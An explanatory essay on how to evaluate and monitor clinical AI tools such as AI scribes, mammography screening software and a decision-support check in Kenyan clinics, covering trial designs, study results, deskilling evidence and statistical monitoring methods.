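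Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that motivation may matter too, because people responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it and so override advice they should have accepted.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

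Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person added anything. The pooled figures are also only a rough guide to decision reliability, because they mix accuracy with speed and creative quality. A positive effect can mean that people finished sooner. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

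Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the papers behind the 2024 result, offers a possible reason. Explanations were associated with better results than people or AI achieved alone when participants also learned whether their answers had been right, and with worse results when they didn't. These comparisons are all between different studies, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

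A clinic can't infer its own result from any of these averages, because in both meta-analyses more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

### Study designs and their weaknesses

| Design | How it works | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover reader study | The same people judge the same cases with and without AI, usually weeks apart | They may remember cases, and no patient depends on their answers |
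| Trial randomised by patient | Chance decides which patients go through the AI chain | The same clinician works both ways, so habits carry over |
| Trial randomised by clinician | Chance decides which clinicians get the AI | Clinicians share patients and advice |
| Trial randomised by site | Chance decides which clinics get the AI | There are usually few sites, and they may differ a lot |
| Staggered rollout | Every site gets the AI, ideally in random order | Later months have more AI, so a change over time can look like an effect of the AI |
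| Before-and-after comparison | The same group works without the AI, then with it | Anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the difference |

Contamination occurs when the AI affects the group that is supposed to work without it. Suppose Dr Ahmed uses an AI scribe for half her patients. She may get used to saying allergies aloud and do so with every patient, which improves her unassisted notes and hides some of the scribe's benefit. Or she may get out of practice at writing notes herself, which makes the scribe look better than it is. Randomising whole clinics avoids most of this, but a trial with six clinics then has only three in each group.

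Before-and-after comparisons are common because they are cheap. If a practice introduces an AI scribe in March and finds fewer prescribing errors by June, the scribe may have reduced the errors, but so may the end of the flu season.

### Deciding what the right answer was

All these designs need a way to tell a good decision from a bad one. The best evidence comes from something neither the clinician nor the AI produced, such as a biopsy or what later happened to the patient. But doctors mostly take biopsies when they already suspect disease, so a study that uses only biopsied patients leaves out many who were obviously healthy.

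Often there is no such evidence, and researchers ask experts instead, as Agarwal and colleagues did for their chest X-rays. Each expert should judge every case independently before discussing it with the others, without knowing whether the clinician had AI assistance. If two treatments are both reasonable, the evaluator should count both as acceptable. Otherwise, the result will partly measure whether the AI favors the same treatments as the experts. It also helps to report how often the experts disagreed and whether the study's conclusion changes when the disputed cases are left out.

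The material the experts review matters as much as the choice of experts. If they judge decisions from the notes, a tool that improves the notes will seem to improve the decisions, even if every patient gets the same treatment as before.

Using an AI model instead of human experts to judge decisions is risky. In a study of an AI safety check in Kenyan clinics (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*), physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool, while GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer. The tool ran on GPT-4o, from the same developer, so GPT-4.1 may have favoured decisions that a similar model had recommended.

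### Clustering and rare failures

Patients who see the same doctor tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one doctor provide less information than 90 patients of 90 doctors. If m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between doctors, the sample is worth only

total patients / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A trial with 9,300 patients and 103 clinicians has about 90 patients per clinician. Even if the correlation between outcomes for the same clinician's patients (ρ) is only 0.02, those 9,300 patients provide about as much information as 3,300 independent ones. An analysis that ignores this correlation will produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

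Rare, severe failures are even harder to detect. A trial needs about 23,500 patients in each group, before allowing for clustering, to have an 80% chance of detecting that such failures have doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000 patients. Most trials are far smaller, so a death that the AI caused will look like bad luck. Evaluators should therefore report severe failures separately and have someone investigate whether the AI contributed to each one.

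The same problem can hide benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi who heard an odd sound in an infant's heart and credits an AI tool with helping her. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she says. Nobody can know what she would have done without the tool, and a trial that follows patients for two weeks would probably not detect such a miss.

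### Eight radiologists and prostate MRI

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, tested all three comparators in one study. Eight radiologists looked at MRI scans from 75 patients, 23 of whom had clinically significant prostate cancer confirmed by biopsy. For each patient, the radiologist gave a diagnosis alone, saw the AI's diagnosis with any suspicious area outlined, and then gave a final diagnosis.

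The radiologists were right in 63.2% of cases without the AI and 66.2% with it, so the assistance seemed to help a little. They still did slightly worse than the AI alone, which was right in 69.3%.

The reason is that the radiologists rarely changed their diagnosis when they disagreed with the AI. They disagreed with it in 22.6 of the 75 cases on average and changed their diagnosis in only 4.6 of them. Chen and colleagues reasonably call this under-reliance, but it had little effect on accuracy. When the radiologists kept their own answer, they were right 44.4% of the time and the AI was right the other 55.6%, so following the AI in those cases would have produced only about two more correct diagnoses per 75 patients.

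The study is small, and its confidence intervals are too narrow for its size. Chen and colleagues report an interval of 64.7% to 73.8% for the AI's accuracy. But the AI gave one answer per patient and got 52 of 75 right, for which the Wilson method gives an interval of about 58% to 79%. The reported interval is narrower because the researchers resampled 400 decisions at a time, although those decisions came from the same 75 patients. Given the wider intervals, the ranking of the AI above the assisted radiologists is tentative.

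The second diagnosis also came straight after the first, so some of the three-point gain may come from looking again. 31% of the test patients had significant cancer, which may not match the proportion in an ordinary clinic.

One result suggests that the same tool could be used to inform a group vote. A majority vote of the eight assisted radiologists was right in 73.3% of cases, which was better than the AI. In a second round with 100 patients, though, the vote was right in 75% of cases and the AI in 76%. Few hospitals can spare eight radiologists per scan.

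### AI in Swedish mammography screening

The Swedish MASAI trial had a much larger sample and a different workflow. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that, in the AI group, software gave each examination a risk level. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones. The software also supported the radiologists as they read.

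Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of a woman's last round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, narrowly met that criterion.

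*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and that the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it. Of the cancers found either at screening or between screenings, screening caught 6.4 of 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 of 6.76 without it. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the 1.4 additional cancers found at screening, and little from the 0.2 fewer that it missed. Some of the additional cancers would have turned up at the next screening, so finding them early may have helped those women. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those would have been unnecessary. The trial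 didn't measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

AI probably did better here than with the prostate scans partly because the process didn't depend only on radiologists changing their minds. The software also determined which mammograms a second radiologist would read, and a human still read every mammogram. But the trial compared two whole processes, so it can't separate the effects of the sorting and the support during reading. It also had no AI-only group.

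Other screening trials used different baselines. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI, and AI alone, each found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. In the Korean AI-STREAM study, AI support raised a single radiologist's detection rate from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women screened. The reviewers calculate an average for the three trials but advise readers not to use it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

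### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers with three years of training and an internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the record so far each time a clinician moves on from a field such as the diagnosis, and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal but has to open and acknowledge a red one before continuing, and she makes every decision herself.

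Penda had to work out when to run the check. It first tried running it when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back.

Korom and colleagues, who include staff of Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians working with and without an AI tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed some of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. The tool prevented one diagnostic error about every 18 visits. But 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said afterwards that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

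In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without.

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups were distributed so differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 23% of the AI patients and 9% of the others, while Pipeline had 2% and 13%. If failure is more common at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted figure is better, but it is uncomfortable that the conclusion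 depends so heavily on the adjustment.

The trial's results therefore allow for a modest benefit but don't establish one. They provide even less evidence about rare, serious harms. Seventeen patients without AI and 14 with it died or went into hospital, which is compatible with AI cutting the odds of these outcomes by 70%, nearly doubling them, or anything in between.

Records improved much more than patients' health did. In the trial, too, experts rated the AI group's notes higher, with 74% higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis, but correct use of antibiotics, treatment of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children did not clearly differ. The headline of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* is true of the ratings but not of the main outcome. The tool prompts clinicians to write more complete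 notes, so experts who see only the notes may credit the clinicians with better care. Most patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does, so there were few failures to prevent.

Another explanation is that clinicians often didn't act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly, and the experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The tool also shares a weakness with the scribes. It receives only what the clinician types, so it can flag an empty field for vital signs but can't account for a symptom she never asked about.

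Contamination may have hidden some of the tool's effect, because Penda had introduced an earlier version in 2024 and clinicians in the control group may already have learned from it. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% as clinicians got used to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues also excluded 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both groups. This kept the groups separate, but it removed the kind of patient whose care depends on one clinician reading another's note.

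### Trials of AI scribes measure time and burden

I found no comparable evidence for AI scribes. None of the six prominent evaluations that Ekstrom lists was randomised. Most compared clinicians' figures before and after they started using a scribe, some after only about a month of use. They measured documentation time and satisfaction, mainly from software logs and clinician surveys.

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned physicians to use one of two AI scribes or to work as usual. Their main outcome was the time physicians spent on each note.

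The time savings are real but vary a lot. Ekstrom cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, though the studies' methods were generally weak. At Kaiser Permanente, an AI scribe reportedly saved more than 7,000 physicians nearly 16,000 hours over 10 weeks, which is less than 14 minutes per physician per week. A study of five US academic health systems found modest reductions in time and a slight increase in the number of visits.

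How professionals use the time AI saves them can affect the reliability of their decisions. A doctor may make fewer errors if she uses that time to check her notes, but more if she uses it to see another patient. A trial that measures only how long the work takes can't distinguish between these outcomes.

### A trial that would measure decisions

A trial of whether an AI scribe improves decisions should randomise whole practices rather than individual doctors, because doctors in the same practice may use each other's notes. If Dr Brown prescribes from Dr Ahmed's notes and only she has the scribe, his patients don't belong to either group. A staggered rollout would also work if the practices start in random order and each collects data for some months before it begins using the scribe.

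Both groups should record a random sample of consultations, with the patients' consent, because otherwise the evaluator would have source data only for the practices with a scribe. The main outcome should be the share of patients for whom someone made an unacceptable decision within, say, three months, with more harmful decisions given more weight. Clinicians who don't know which group a patient was in would judge this from the recording, the prescriptions and referrals, and what happened next. They should see the signed note only after deciding what should have happened, because its style could reveal whether the practice used a scribe and its omissions could mislead them too.

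To detect a fall in unacceptable decisions from 5% to 4%, such a trial would need about 6,700 patients per group, or nearly 19,000 if clustering has the same effect as in the earlier example. This is probably why researchers prefer to measure time.

Researchers could first answer part of the question with a cheaper experiment. They take 200 recorded consultations and obtain two signed notes for each, one that the doctor wrote unaided and one that AI drafted and a doctor reviewed. Other doctors, who never met the patients, then receive one of the two notes at random and a follow-up problem, such as a sore throat that has got worse, and decide what to prescribe. Because both notes describe the same patient, differences between patients largely cancel out. If a note omits a penicillin allergy, the error shows up as a wrong prescription, which no patient takes. The researchers could add the unedited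 AI draft as a third version to measure what the review contributes.

This would go further than comparing the quality of notes, since a note can be badly organised and still lead to the right treatment. But it would not capture what happens in the consultation, such as a doctor listening better because she isn't typing.

### Who should judge first

In the first round of the prostate study, the radiologists made a decision before they saw the AI's output. In the second round, at least a month later, they saw the AI's output from the start. Before this round, Chen and colleagues also showed them how they and the AI had performed. On the 50 patients who appeared in both rounds, the radiologists were right in 65.7% of cases when they decided first and 64.7% when they saw the AI's output first. In the second round, they agreed with the AI somewhat more often and were faster, with a median of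 116 seconds per case compared with 145. Because the order and the feedback changed together, the study can't separate their effects.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice keeps the clinician's view independent, but may also make her cling to it. Another option is to keep her judgement and the AI's separate, and ask someone else when they conflict.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten existing datasets, including skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake news, to compare giving people the AI's advice with an alternative method. In the alternative, one person and the AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 points overall.

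The gain comes from the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. The table applies the researchers' averages to 100 cases.

| | AI right, first person wrong (21 cases) | AI wrong, first person right (13 cases) | Right decisions in these 34 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person sees the AI's advice | 34% right, or 7.1 | 80% right, or 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 71% right, or 14.9 | 47% right, or 6.1 | 21.0 |

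People who had already made up their minds rejected most advice, good or bad. The second person had no position to defend, so she sided with the AI much more often when it was right. She also sided with it more often when it was wrong, because people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as an AI.

The method needs a reasonably good AI. It was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the method would lose its advantage once the AI was right in fewer than about 53% of cases. In these datasets, the AI was right in 77%. The method also needs competent people. It did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone did barely better than chance.

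Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining answers that people had already given, so the study doesn't show that the method works in a busy department. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the tie-break needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and a clinic that paid for that much extra time could spend it on the decisions made with AI advice instead. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, the second person doesn't review the case.

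An AI scribe always writes the first draft, but Dr Ahmed could still write down the most important facts before she opens it. She could type the patient's allergies, any changes in medication and what she promised to do, and the software could show her where her list and the draft differ. This would use up some of the time the scribe saves. Testing her on drafts with planted errors, with and without the list, would show whether the list helps her catch more omissions.

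## Checking that the result holds over time

Suppose a clinic tests its AI scribe and finds that it leaves fewer serious errors than the old way of working. That result applies to one version of the software, used by particular doctors for particular patients, and all of these can change.

### Why a good first result can expire

A vendor can replace the language model behind an AI scribe overnight. The products that Fox and colleagues audited didn't supply a version number, so a clinic might not notice the change. Even if a new version makes fewer mistakes, it may make different ones that doctors haven't learned to look for.

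The work changes too. A clinic that tested its scribe on routine visits in English may later use it for visits with an interpreter, or for referral letters. Everyday use may not reveal a failure. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis-prediction model already in clinical use that scored only 0.63 in an outside validation, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Reviewers may also become less careful over time. In the Kenyan clinics, Korom and colleagues tracked how often clinicians ended a visit with a red alert still showing. Among the clinicians who did this most often, the rate rose again towards the end of the active deployment period.

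The practice may use the time the scribe saves to see more patients, which leaves less time for checking drafts. A doctor who rarely writes notes herself may also gradually lose the skills she needs to notice what a draft leaves out.

### Detection without AI in Polish colonoscopy clinics

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then used it on some dates but not others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

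In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI (145 of 648). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

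This was an observational before-and-after comparison, and other things changed besides the AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

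Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. They had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying.

One of the study's figures strengthens this objection. With AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the original 28.4%, although this difference could be due to chance. If the doctors were busier or the patients had fewer adenomas, detection would fall both with and without AI. But it would also fall in both cases if the doctors had become less attentive and the software only partly made up for it.

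It is also unclear whether patients were worse off, because the average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after.

A comparison can also go wrong if it starts too late. In the second period, detection was 2.9 points higher with AI than without it (25.3% against 22.4%), but detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than in the first period. Someone who looked only at the second period would conclude that AI had raised detection. This is another reason for a clinic to keep its measurements from before the scribe arrived.

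### A Norwegian trial without a clear loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

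| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result, because the confidence interval for the experienced endoscopists runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. With 24% lower odds, their detection rate would fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as in Poland.

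On average, the less experienced endoscopists did their last phase about 17 months after their first, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. A clinic whose scribe breaks down for an afternoon is closer to the Polish study, and a clinic that has given up its scribe is closer to the Norwegian one.

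In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool takes over one part of a task, doctors may shift their attention to the other parts. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

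### Whether people learn from AI or lean on it

Using AI can also teach people. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), medical novices diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans. Those who never had AI were right in 68% of cases. Accuracy was 71% for those who had AI only during training, 75% for those who had it only while diagnosing, and 81% for those who had it throughout. In a second experiment, novices who had AI for their first 15 cases were 10 percentage points more accurate on the next 15, which they diagnosed without AI, than novices who had never had it.

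In the first experiment, however, novices who had AI only in training or only while diagnosing caught a smaller share of the actual cancers than those without AI, by 5 and 9 percentage points respectively. Their overall accuracy still rose because they raised fewer false alarms. If a missed cancer does much more harm than a false alarm, their decisions may have become less reliable.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from online participants who solved fraction problems. Some could use a chatbot that already had the answers, until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the larger of two such experiments, these participants solved 71% of those last problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had the chatbot.

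Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the two groups could explain the gap. They also weren't paid more for correct answers, so the experiment tested motivation as much as skill.

The two sets of results may differ because the AI left different amounts of work to the person. The novices still had to examine each scan, while the online participants could simply copy an answer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) finds a similar pattern in other studies. A GPT-4 tutor improved high-school students' practice results by 48% but lowered their later unaided exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss.

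Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. Software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned it without AI. But in another experiment that Fan reviews, access to AI raised unaided test scores. Fan finds it plausible that AI affects learning by changing how much people think, but considers this unproven because the experiments varied the tool people had rather than how much thinking they did.

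A scribe produces a finished note, so it is probably more like the chatbot that gives answers. Still, most of these experiments are short and involve learners, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results don't establish lasting skill loss. The evidence on trainee doctors is also thin. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that endoscopists who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists.

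A clinic can't judge its doctors' unaided skill from work they did with AI, so it has to test them without the tool. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that predictions based on people's assisted results overestimated how well those who had asked for AI help would later do alone.

### Whether errors become more alike

A second opinion is most useful when the second doctor makes different mistakes from the first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains why AI could undermine this benefit. If many people consult the same few models and absorb the models' biases, their errors no longer cancel out.

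He and colleagues tested this by simulating committees from the novices' separate diagnoses. Two novices judged each scan, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. The committees were more accurate than individuals but less accurate than they would have been if the novices' errors had been independent. This shortfall was 0.06 without AI, 0.07 when the novices had AI only in training, and 0.02 when they had AI while diagnosing.

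In this experiment, using AI while diagnosing made the novices' errors less alike, possibly because the AI corrected blind spots they shared. Experienced doctors may share fewer blind spots, so AI could make their errors more alike. The study tested one AI system, and no real committee met.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that each site must measure how much clinicians' errors overlap with the AI's on the same cases. A doctor and a language model may both fixate on a first impression, but in different patients. A model may also have learned doctors' mistaken habits from medical texts. A clinic that uses an AI checker could give it the same planted-error tests as its doctors, compare the results, and repeat the comparison after every major update.

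### Teaching and testing note review

In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) propose teaching note review as a separate skill. They are most concerned about trainees, who have a strong reason to adopt scribes. In one study of five US academic health centres, resident physicians saved 94 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, compared with an average of 13 minutes for all users.

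The proposal covers four abilities, each with its own exercise:

- Finding and correcting errors. After a simulated visit, the trainee reviews a draft with planted errors that get harder over time.
- Judging whether the note reflects the reasoning in the visit. The trainee gets a draft in which every fact is true but the emphasis is wrong, then corrects it and explains the changes.
- Writing a good note without AI, in regular "AI-off" exercises throughout training.
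- Knowing when to trust the software. The trainee decides whether to use, edit or override drafts from easy and difficult visits, and compares her confidence in her review with the number of errors she caught.

Raka and colleagues want trainees to learn to write notes before editing AI drafts, because writing is how they first learn to reason about a case. A trainee who starts with drafts may never acquire this skill, which experienced doctors risk losing. The researchers looked at public information from 25 leading US medical schools, and none of the AI curricula they found explicitly covered scribes.

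Nobody has tested the programme yet. We don't know how often doctors must write their own notes to stay good at reviewing drafts, or whether writing notes helps with reviewing at all. But even if the exercises don't preserve the skill, they let a clinic see whether it is declining. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend regular work without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it.

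### What to check, and how often

A monitoring programme should begin with a monthly random sample of, say, 100 signed notes. Someone other than the doctor who signed each note compares it and its original draft with the recording. This gives the draft error rate, the detection rate and the residual error rate, so the clinic can see whether a change came from the software or from its doctors. At 15 minutes per note, the work takes 25 hours a month. A smaller clinic could check fewer notes but would wait longer for an answer.

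It also makes sense to take extra samples from visits where errors are more likely or more dangerous, such as those with several speakers, an interpreter or a change of medication. The clinic shouldn't simply add these to the random sample. Suppose 10% of visits are high-risk, and the clinic finds six serious errors in 150 high-risk notes (4%) and one in 150 others (0.67%). Pooling them gives 7 in 300, or 2.3%. Weighting each group by its share of visits gives the right estimate:

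0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 0.67% ≈ 1.0%

The clinic should repeat its planted-error test about every six months and after any major update, with new notes but the same mix of errors. It can then tell whether its doctors still catch enough errors to beat the baseline.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to sample, but they greatly undercount errors, because people can report only what they notice and often don't bother to report even that. If the random sample suggests that 1% of 10,000 notes, or about 100, contain a serious error, and staff have reported four, the reports cover about 4% of them. A fall in reports may therefore mean that the notes have improved or that people have stopped looking. One serious report justifies an investigation, but a lack of reports is very weak evidence of safety.

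Editing data from the software can be an early warning. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, doctors left 14.9% of 960 drafts unedited, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. These figures alone don't show who reviews well. But if a doctor who used to change 10% of the words now changes 1%, either the drafts have improved or she has stopped reading them, and a few extra checks could show which.

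### The rule of three

If the clinic checks 300 random notes and finds no serious error, the true rate could still be above zero. With a true rate p, the chance that n independent notes contain no serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 300 notes contain no serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 3/300, or 1%. With only 30 such notes, the bound is about 10%, and a clinic would need 3,000 to lower it to 1 in 1,000.

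The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 if the sample contains one serious error and 6.3 if it contains two. One error in 300 notes therefore gives an upper bound of about 1.6%.

In a health system that signs 50,000 notes a year, a rate below 1% still allows for up to 500 serious errors. The rule also assumes that the people checking the notes find every error. If they find only 78%, the bound rises to 3/(300 × 0.78), or about 1.3%.

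The notes must also come from the same version of the software. If the vendor changes the model after 200 clean notes, the count starts again at zero.

### Control charts

Error rates vary from month to month by chance, and a clinic that reacts to every increase will waste a lot of effort. A control chart plots the monthly rate with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. If p is the usual error rate and n the number of notes checked each month, the limits are

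p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose 20% of signed notes usually contain an error of any kind and the clinic checks 100 a month. The limits are then 8% and 32%, so a month at 27% is no reason for alarm by itself. A month at 5% deserves attention, because the checkers may have become careless.

Such a chart reacts slowly. If the true rate jumped from 20% to 30%, the monthly rate would have about a 30% chance of crossing the upper limit each month, so the alarm would take between three and four months on average. To catch smaller but lasting changes, the clinic can also investigate when eight months in a row are above the usual rate. It should calculate the limits from an initial stable period and keep them fixed, because limits that it kept updating would rise as quality slowly declined.

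Serious errors are too rare for this chart. At a rate of 1%, a clinic that checks 100 notes a month finds about one serious error. It can instead plot the number of notes checked between serious errors, and investigate when the gaps get shorter.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before the rollout, the clinic should decide which results would lead it to keep, change or withdraw the scribe, and who will make that decision. By the time a bad result arrives, the clinic will have paid for the scribe and its doctors will be used to it, so people will look for reasons to discount the result.

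In this invented example, the clinic considers serious errors acceptable in 1% of signed notes but not in 3%. Every three months it counts the serious errors in 300 random notes. The last two columns show how likely each decision is if the true rate is 1% or 3%.

| Serious errors in 300 notes | Decision | If the true rate is 1% | If the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Continue | 82% | 5% |
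| 5 to 7 | Change how the clinic uses the tool | 17% | 27% |
| 8 or more | Withdraw it | 1% | 68% |

The clinic would rarely withdraw an acceptable tool or leave an unacceptable one unchanged. But if the true rate were 2%, it would choose to change how it uses the tool a little less than half the time, and otherwise be about as likely to continue as to withdraw. A larger sample would make these cases easier to tell apart. The clinic should set its own limits based on its baseline and harm weights.

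The clinic should respond to some events before the next count. If an error in a draft contributes to a severe injury, the clinic could suspend the scribe until somebody has investigated. If doctors catch a smaller share of planted errors than the break-even rate, which was 52% in the earlier example, the clinic could give them more time for review or add a second reviewer. When the vendor announces an update, a few doctors could try it first while the clinic checks an extra sample.

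The clinic should also define "change", or sending a reminder email will end up counting as one. The change could be limiting the scribe to simple visits, or requiring doctors to list allergies and medication changes before they open the draft. The clinic should then test again, and withdraw the tool if the second result is no better.

Withdrawing the scribe is realistic only if the clinic can still work without it. If the clinic has filled the saved time with extra appointments, its doctors will have no time to write notes, and those who trained with the scribe may never have learned to write them well. The clinic could test this by switching the scribe off for one day every few months.
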